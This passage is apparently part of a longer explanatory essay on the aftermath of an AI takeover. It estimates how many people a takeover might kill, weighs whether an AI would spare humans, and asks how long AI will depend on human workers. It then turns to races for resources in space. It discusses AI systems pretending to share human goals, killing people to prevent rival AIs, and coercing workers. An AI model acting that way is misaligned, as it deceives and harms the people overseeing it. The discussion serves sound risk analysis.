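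1. The chance that none of the three causes extinction is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.96, or about 78%. The chance of extinction is therefore about 22%, which is close to Greenblatt's 25%.
2. If humanity survives, violence during the takeover kills about 21% of people on average, and industrial expansion about 18%. Together they kill 1 − (0.79 × 0.82), or 35%, which matches Greenblatt's figure for these cases.
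3. Using his 25% for extinction, average deaths come to 25% + (0.75 × 35%), or about 51%.

The inputs are one researcher's judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. Greenblatt calls them "pretty low-effort notes". They also assume that a takeover has happened, so if the chance of a takeover were 20%, the chance of extinction by this route would be 5%.

Some researchers are more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If he expected extinction only through a takeover and accepted Greenblatt's 25%, he would have to think a takeover was more than 40% likely.

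Paul Christiano's view is close to Greenblatt's. In a reply to Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. In September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that if people permanently lost control of superintelligence, "most people could die".

One critic of Greenblatt's estimates expects advanced AI either to kill relatively few people or to wipe out humanity. People who saw an AI making the Earth uninhabitable would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or try to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids also keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths can rise suddenly. If AI did take over, the critic expects that about 89% of people would die on average.

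The conquest of Mexico fell between these extremes. Most people in central Mexico died, but the Spanish had a use for the survivors. An AI that still needed human workers might also stop well short of extermination, so middle outcomes are most plausible if an AI takes over early.

### What it would cost to spare people

Most of Greenblatt's 25% comes from industrial expansion. An AI that controlled the world might cover it with factories and power plants until the waste heat boiled the oceans, killing everyone even if the AI had no wish to harm them.

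To keep people alive, the AI might have to build shelters for them or pause some of its construction. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. For an AI that wanted to settle as much of the universe as possible, we can estimate the cost of the delay:

1. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A spacecraft leaving now at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away.
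2. Leaving a year later would reduce this distance by about one light year.
3. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the reachable universe lost is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion.
4. A month's delay would cost a twelfth as much, or about one part in 66 billion.

This agrees with Greenblatt's figure of less than a billionth of long-run resources. Christiano estimates between a billionth and a trillionth. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is only about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting the environment and many other things.

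An AI with even a slight concern for people might therefore keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks such a concern could come from its training. It could also come from bargaining, if the AI expected to meet aliens who would offer it something in exchange for human survival. However, even a tiny share of the universe is an enormous amount of matter. An AI that always devoted a billionth of its resources to human survival would give up that much, but an AI that valued human survival less than one extra galaxy might not.

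Greenblatt also describes several cases in which slight concern would not be enough:

- **Impatience.** If an AI valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait, a month's delay would cost it 1%, which is hundreds of millions of times more than the cost to a patient AI. But an AI this impatient would also have less reason to attempt a takeover, and might prefer to make a deal with people.
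- **An industrial race.** Suppose two equal AIs double their factories every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. Christiano thought conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
- **Neglect.** Organisations rarely get round to their smallest priorities, however cheap they are. An AI might be better at this, but it could also make a mistake.

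Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to spare people, and a 20% chance that this reason would not be enough. Slight concern therefore has a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) of saving most people from industrial expansion. He raises this figure a little because the AI might care much more, or might not want to expand quickly, and so arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

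Keeping people alive also takes fewer resources than preserving their world. The AI might put them in shelters while it destroyed every forest and city outside. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably still use less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

### Whether an AI would care at all

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that an actor needs a reason to give something up, even when it would lose very little. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The Earth has a radius of about 6,400 km and is 150 million km from the Sun, so it receives (6,400 ÷ 300,000,000)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't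 hand it over unless he wants to.

People could not rely on trade either. A country can gain by trading with a less productive neighbour, but it might gain more by taking the neighbour's land. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to gain more by using sunlight itself than by leaving it to people in exchange for anything they could offer. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of their hay.

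Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so an AI that did not care about them would have a reason to kill them before they created a rival. A reader replied that an advanced AI could assign several robot guards to every person using a negligible share of its resources. That would remove the threat, but the AI would still need a reason to guard people rather than kill them.

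Greenblatt and Christiano agree that an AI with no concern for people, and nothing to gain by sparing them, would probably kill them. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how likely such indifference is. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He also accepts that it might slightly dislike people, and since sparing them takes so few resources, even that could be enough to make it kill them.

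Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's slight concern for humans would help much. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way. People who want to protect nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked humans might similarly alter them to suit its other preferences. It might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them.

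These examples show that slight concern could go badly wrong, but not how often it would. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of concern for people, so some trace of that concern might survive in a much more capable AI. But if an AI has seized power against its builders' wishes, their training has already failed in at least one important way.

### Why a weaker attacker may kill more

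A very powerful AI would hardly need violence to stay in control. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely using less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker AI might not be able to watch everyone or find every hidden weapon, so it might kill people because it could not be sure of controlling them. It might also threaten mass killing to make governments back down, and carry out the threat if they refused.

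The same applies to a human attacker. A state that could disable its enemy's missiles by hacking would not have to bomb them, and very accurate warheads would kill far fewer civilians than inaccurate ones. Taking control with little destruction therefore requires more capability than taking control regardless of the damage. Showing that an actor could win a ruinous war does little to show that it could take control without one.

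Failed attempts could also be deadly. Suppose ten rogue AIs each had a 5% chance of starting a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity. If these chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even if none of the AIs took control. Greenblatt thinks measures to prevent such attempts could save many lives even if an AI eventually took over.

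But some weak attackers have reasons for restraint. Cortés would have ended his own campaign if he had massacred his local allies. An AI that still needed human helpers would also have to avoid uniting everyone against it. The most dangerous attacker may therefore be one that can survive without people but cannot yet control them reliably.

### How long AI will need people

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND says he and two colleagues examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and concluded that it would be immensely hard but not impossible. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. One of the team's four conditions for causing extinction was that the AI could keep operating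 without human support.

AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone today would probably doom itself. People run the power stations that supply its electricity and make the replacement parts for those stations. The AI's chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires factories, mines and specialists in many countries. Much of what these specialists know is not written down. Killing everyone would therefore be an enormous risk for an AI with long-term goals.

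The AI could practise these jobs first, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice if it began running its own chip factories. They would find it much harder to notice that an AI was only pretending to share their goals. The argument is weaker if the AI is impatient or does not care about its own survival, as with human murderers who also kill themselves.

An AI might not need the whole supply chain at once. If everyone died, most demand for electricity would disappear, and the surviving chips might last until a few thousand capable robots could make new ones. This would be risky, but an AI might accept more risk if it expected people to shut it down or build a rival.

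Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten. When she debated the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he gave a median estimate of 50 years, with a less than 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does.

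Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about physical work. Cotra thinks the main thing robots lack is good control by AI, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks robots' hands and joints are also far from matching ours, and that a robot which breaks down every week is not much use. He adds that small delivery robots already worked well six years ago but are still not everywhere. Robots have kept improving in tests in 2026, which favours Cotra on control, but the tests provide little evidence about how long a robot lasts or what it costs to repair.

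Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robots. Since robots wear out and need repairs, the total built would have to be higher. If factories make 10,000 suitable robots this year and double production every year, they will have made just over 10 million after ten years. If production doubles every six months instead, the total will pass 10 million during the sixth year.

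AI's dependence on people does not protect everyone equally. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are currently needed to sustain AI. Forty million would be only 0.5% of the world's population, although those workers would also need farmers, doctors and others to support them. Cotra wants researchers to track how quickly the number falls. Once it fell to a few thousand, an AI might coerce or recruit enough people to keep itself running.

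An AI could also take control long before it was self-sufficient. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a possible intermediate step where superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Those workers could be building the robots that replace them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, argues that an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. Its need for human workers might therefore delay a mass killing without preventing one.

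### When rulers no longer need workers

A human ruler whose AI and robots did all the work would have less reason for restraint, because killing the population would no longer reduce production. People might not even be useful as advisers. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* (If Anyone Builds It) notes that a human and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone.

Factories and power stations would still be valuable, but a ruler with robots could replace them much faster than we can today. If industry doubled every year, a war that destroyed seven-eighths of it would set the ruler back only three years. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, recovery would take about 70 years. A ruler might therefore be more willing to fight a destructive war, as long as enough robots and chip factories survived to rebuild.

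Keeping people alive would also become much more affordable. Spending $1,000 a year on each of 8 billion people would cost $8 trillion, or about 7% of today's world output. If output grew a hundredfold, the same spending would be about 0.07% of output. Yudkowsky's point about Arnault applies here too, because a rich ruler would still have to want to pay.

Most human rulers would have reasons to keep people alive that an AI might lack. They have families and friends, and usually some sympathy for strangers. Many also want admirers and a place in history. Early in their rule they would still need engineers and officials, and a massacre might turn their own supporters against them. These reasons depend much more on the ruler's character than rulers' past need for workers did.

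Oil states give some idea of how much rulers can differ when they do not depend on their citizens' labour. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and employs most working citizens in government jobs. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's family became very rich from oil while most people stayed poor. Even Kuwait does not offer the same benefits to the foreigners who make up about two-thirds of its residents, and most of a world ruler's subjects would be foreigners.

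A ruler might also see people as a danger, especially if a small group could build an AI to overthrow the regime. If the ruler's surveillance was good, confiscating chips and watching laboratories would be enough to prevent this. A less secure ruler might turn to deportation or mass killing. If the ruler's AI was not really loyal, the ruler's wish to spare people might not protect them.

### Alive without a say

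People could survive a takeover and still lose most of what they value. The outcomes below differ in which of these things they destroy.

| Outcome | People now alive | Cities and institutions | Say over the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human ruler seizes power without a war | Survive | Cities survive, but elections and courts may not | One person or small group decides |
| An AI takes over but preserves the Earth | Survive | Mostly survive | People decide only what the AI lets them |
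| An AI moves people into shelters | Survive | Destroyed | Almost none |
| An AI kills everyone | Die | Destroyed or abandoned | None |

The difference between a 25% and a 95% chance of extinction matters enormously to someone who cares mainly about the people now alive. Soares cares most about the distant future, so he has spent little time on whether people might survive in some small corner of the universe. On their book's website, he and Yudkowsky write that it would be a "cosmic-scale tragedy" if people ended up with only a tiny sliver of the universe. Greenblatt also expects that a takeover would make the future much worse even if it spared people. He thinks the exact death toll should usually make little difference to what people do about the risk, because they should try to prevent a takeover either way.

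People could still live well after such a takeover. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity could look after people as well as physics allowed with the resources it chose to provide. People might be healthier and richer than anyone is today, and still make their own decisions about work, family and local government. But if the AI later decided to reduce their share of resources, they could not stop it.

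## The race for resources in space

Nearly all the resources that a world ruler might keep or share are beyond Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the planet, and humanity uses about a ten-thousandth as much energy as that light carries. An actor that captured a small part of the light that misses Earth could outproduce everyone on Earth combined. Some writers therefore expect rivals who cannot dominate one another on Earth to keep competing in space.

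### Building a Dyson swarm

A Dyson swarm is many separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In the 1960s, the physicist Freeman Dyson popularised the idea of surrounding a star to capture its energy. Separate collectors would be much easier to build than a solid shell because they would not have to withstand large forces.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how quickly machines could build a swarm by taking apart the planet Mercury. The first collectors power the mining, the mined material becomes more collectors, and these power faster mining. Their model assumes that:

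- Machines do all the work, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes useful energy on Mercury.
- A tenth of this energy throws material into space, and the rest goes on processing and waste.
- It takes five years to turn material into collectors and put them in orbit.
- Half of the planet is suitable material.

A simplified calculation shows how fast such a swarm could grow:

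1. Sunlight near Mercury carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. One square kilometre of panels therefore supplies 3 billion watts of useful power, of which 300 million lift material.
2. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so the machines lift 33 kg a second, and half of it is suitable.
3. Each square metre of collector needs about 3.9 kg, so five years of mining provides enough for about 670 square kilometres.
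4. If every five-year round multiplied the area by 670, six rounds would produce 670⁶, or about 9 × 10¹⁶, square kilometres. Surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance takes about 4 × 10¹⁶.

In the full model, the process takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mining happens in the last four years. Processing adds a five-year delay to each round, but the swarm grows 670-fold per round, so its doubling time is only slightly over six months.

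A tiny part of the swarm would give its owner an enormous advantage. About 6,100 square kilometres of collectors at Mercury's distance, roughly the area of Delaware, would supply as much power as the world used in 2019. In the simplified calculation, the swarm passes that size within ten years.

The engineering might take much longer. thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, criticises the plan to dismantle Mercury, and Armstrong and Sandberg worry about how to cool the planet's core. Their figures imply that processing and waste would use about 1.3 × 10²³ watts during the last four years. If 1% of that heated Mercury's surface evenly, the surface would reach about 3,900°C, above the boiling point of iron. Mining many small, cold asteroids instead would spread the heat. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* is also more cautious about speed, and estimates that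 a swarm based around Mars could match the world's 2019 power use within fifty years.

### Winning a share or winning everything

Tom Davidson's article for Forethought argues that superexponential growth could let one country outgrow the rest on Earth. It also considers that a country might use a temporary lead to claim most of the Solar System's energy. A country with a modest lead, such as 60% of world output, would become dominant if it could claim over 90% of the new resources, but claiming only 60% would leave it no more dominant than before.

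Even dividing space resources in proportion to economic output could make an existing lead permanent. A country that temporarily produced 90% of world output could claim 90% of the Solar System, and other countries would then be unable to catch up when its growth slowed.

A head start could turn a modest lead into near-total control. Suppose two countries start with 60% and 40% of the industry needed to expand in space. Once each country begins expanding, its space industry doubles every six months until no resources are left to claim.

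| Head start of the larger country | Its share of the resources |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 6 months | 75% |
| 1 year | 86% |
| 2 years | 96% |
| 4 years | 99.7% |

The smaller country would have a strong reason to start at once, or to threaten war if it could not. Davidson suggests that the leader might avoid this by credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty.

The leader might also try to keep its rivals on the ground. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether debris around Earth could stop anyone from leaving. At present, debris would end roughly one in two million outbound missions. Even if the danger rose 500,000-fold, about 78% of launches would get through, because a rocket crosses the most crowded region in minutes. Forethought worries more about an actor that deliberately released huge amounts of debris after establishing a self-sustaining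 base beyond Earth. But this would be difficult to do quickly or secretly, and better shielding might defeat it.

### Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, divides the contest for lasting control into three stages. First, an actor might take control of Earth using superintelligence or self-replicating machines. If none does, one might take control of the Solar System with a Dyson swarm. If that fails too, the contest moves to the galaxy, where the winner would have to reach most other stars before its rivals.

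Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the contest for the galaxy almost none. An actor with a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could launch much better starships than anyone without one, and could stop its rivals' ships from leaving the solar system.

He thinks construction of a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. In his model, the first builder's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years. If the first builder started with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. He also doubts that several owners could share the Sun for long, since each could build closer to it and shade the others' collectors.

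Stone underestimates how much energy a swarm of solar collectors could supply. He writes that 0.1% of a swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and 0.1% of that is about 21 billion times the power the world used in 2019. Collectors that were one-third efficient would supply about 7 billion times as much, which is still ten times his figure. The multiple depends heavily on what "Earth's energy" means, however, because 0.1% of the Sun's output is only about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

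His readers raised several objections:

- **Secrecy.** Stone gives about a 20% chance that a builder could disguise a swarm as asteroid mining, and thinks the disguise would not last long. One reader replied that the project would first need a research programme bigger than Apollo, which nobody could hide.
- **Missing technology.** The same reader pointed out that most of the necessary machines do not exist, and that the few groups working on them are short of money.
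- **Alert rivals.** Another reader argued that any country able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth. Everyone with that technology would be racing to grow, so nobody would sit out for a year.
- **An earlier decision.** Davidson guessed that industry could grow so much on Earth that one actor would gain a decisive advantage before going to space.

Stone concedes part of the last objection, saying he would be scared of a superintelligence on Earth even if he controlled a Dyson swarm run by AGI. The swarm's owner would also have to turn its energy into goods or weapons, and rivals on Earth could reach the early collectors. The four-year figure is therefore best understood as the advantage of a builder whom nobody copies or attacks during that time.

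### Burning the cosmic commons

If nobody wins control of the Solar System, a race between many colonisers could destroy much of what they are competing for. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who settle a star, build up its industry and send ships to further stars. If some colonies paused to build pleasant societies while others put everything into launching ships, the hurried colonies' ships would reach the next stars first. After many generations, nearly all the colonies at the frontier would descend from those that sacrificed the most for speed, whatever the original colonists had wanted.

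At Hanson's frontier, only one of the ships each colony launches survives, on average, to found another colony. If two survived, the colony could have used the spare resources to get there faster. Colonies would also put far more resources into each ship to make it tougher. Suppose one ship in a million survives a journey on which the danger per kilometre is constant. Making ships tough enough to halve that danger would raise the survival rate to one in a thousand, so a colony would gain even if each ship took up to 1,000 times the resources to build.

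Hanson compares the race for resources in space to a "wildfire" that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that take too long to exploit would remain, and slower colonists might use them later. But colonists who fell behind would keep trying to catch up with the frontier instead of building stable civilisations.

His result assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, and that colonies have different values and make their own decisions. It also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so the first to land there keeps it. Finally, selection needs many generations of colonies, and later work undermines this assumption most.

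Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation could skip most of those generations by launching probes from one swarm directly at every galaxy it could reach. Two or three generations could then settle every reachable star. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. Even in the most energy-intensive version of the plan, which uses fusion rockets to slow the probes down, launching them all would take six hours of the swarm's energy output. If the machines weighed 500 tonnes, as in a conservative design from 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years of output, which is still a very small part of a star's lifetime.

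A launch that takes so few resources need not waste much, but the colonisers might use more to beat one another. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) examines how much they would gain by doing so. Suppose a civilisation makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy for launching them. The probes then travel at c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. Converting half the mass into energy gets them to 87% of the speed of light, and converting 90% gets them to 99.5% but leaves only a fifth as many probes.

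Over a billion light years, the faster probes would arrive about 150 million years sooner, ignoring the expansion of the universe. That could be worth the extra energy if the first to arrive keeps the galaxy. Collisions with dust limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and energy spent beyond that limit is useless. Rivals might then launch more and more probes as "lottery tickets", which could use up any amount of resources.

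Sandberg also finds that the contest can be winner-takes-all. If two groups start together with equally good technology and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send a faster probe to every target. A group with 51% of the resources might therefore get everything. The weaker group's best hope is surprise, such as launching secretly or concentrating on a few galaxies.

Rushing can also be a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the Solar System's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The other group first gathers resources from nearby stars, then launches a faster probe and arrives after 214 years.

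### Attack and defence over long distances

Colonisers might also fight over places that others have already settled. Rob Wiblin, a host of *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, summarises an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which concludes that defenders who prepare would have a large advantage in a war between galaxies. In the example, neighbouring galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart. An attacker's laser would arrive without warning, but it would be aimed at where the target had been millions of years earlier, so defenders could survive by spreading out and moving unpredictably. An object travelling at 90% of the speed of light could correct its course, but defenders would have up to a quarter of a million years' warning and would only have to push it slightly aside.

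Invasion fleets are at an even greater disadvantage, according to Millidge in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). The ships must carry the fuel they need to slow down, and the attacker must accelerate that fuel as well. This quickly becomes impractical at higher speeds. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, stopping a 30-gram payload with a fusion rocket takes a launch mass of about 20 kg from half the speed of light and nearly 14 tonnes from 80%.

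Sandberg notes that a defender could also destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, which would leave the invader worse off than before. That prospect deters only attackers who want the resources, so someone who wanted to destroy another civilisation for ideological reasons might still attack.

These advantages would not protect people in the Solar System. At its closest, Mercury is only about five light-minutes from Earth, and both planets follow predictable orbits. Wiblin warns that a Dyson swarm around a star would be an easy target, as Earth is now. An actor that controlled the first large swarm might therefore be able to threaten everyone else long before defence had any advantage.

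Writers disagree about how dangerous a settled universe would be. In Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres used evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture of conflict "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and argues that delaying settlement is more dangerous. If Millidge is right about defence, distant civilisations would have little to gain from conquering one another, but there could still be a destructive fight over who leaves the Solar System first.

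### Dividing space in advance

Rivals could avoid the race by agreeing who gets what before anyone leaves. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. That era may be short, because a ship already travelling at nearly the speed of light is hard to catch.

An agreement would be easiest to enforce before anyone had a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probe, travelling at 80% of the speed of light, has as much kinetic energy as the world would use in about a year and a half at the 2019 rate. Inspectors could hardly miss preparations for such a launch now, but a complete swarm could supply the energy in about 14 millionths of a second, even if its launcher wasted half.

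Current law leaves largely open who may own resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory there, but governments disagree about whether companies may own what they mine. American law and the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, allow it. The Council on Foreign Relations (2025) notes that more than ninety countries are now active in space, and that the existing treaties were not written with so many in mind. No international body can manage even satellite traffic on its own.

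There is some precedent for restraint. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Space Security*, observe that armed forces have limited what they do in space because they all want to keep using it. But Michael Byers told theAnalysis.news that low Earth orbit is already a tragedy of the commons, as companies launch thousands of satellites and debris accumulates. Every country quickly loses something if orbits become unusable, whereas a country that broke an agreement about distant galaxies might gain enormous resources and never face the countries it had cheated.

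Sandberg doubts that settling space must waste much, but he warns that bad rules, or none, could cause huge losses once colonies are too far apart to coordinate. He cites an argument that nearly all the value of the universe's resources comes from using them in the far future. On that view, colonies that used them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, even if the colonies never fought.

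A single ruler could prevent the race without any treaty, but how well the resources were used would then depend on that ruler's values. Suppose competition wastes 20% of the resources and leaves the rest to ten equal owners, each with an independent 50% chance of using its share well. On average, they use 40% of the original resources well, and the chance that all ten use their shares badly is only about 0.1%. A single ruler with the same 50% chance loses nothing to competition and so uses 50% well on average, but has a 50% chance of using none of the resources well. If the kind of person or AI that seizes total power has only a 30% chance of using the resources well, the single ruler's average falls to 30%, which is worse than the ten owners' 40%.

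Dividing space among many owners also carries risks. Stone expects that if billions of civilisations each did as they liked, some would create enormous suffering. He is about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe, though he also expects that an actor who seized sole control would probably do something awful. If defenders had the advantage, either outcome would be hard to correct, because distance would protect a cruel civilisation from anyone trying to rescue its victims, just as it would protect a peaceful one from invasion.
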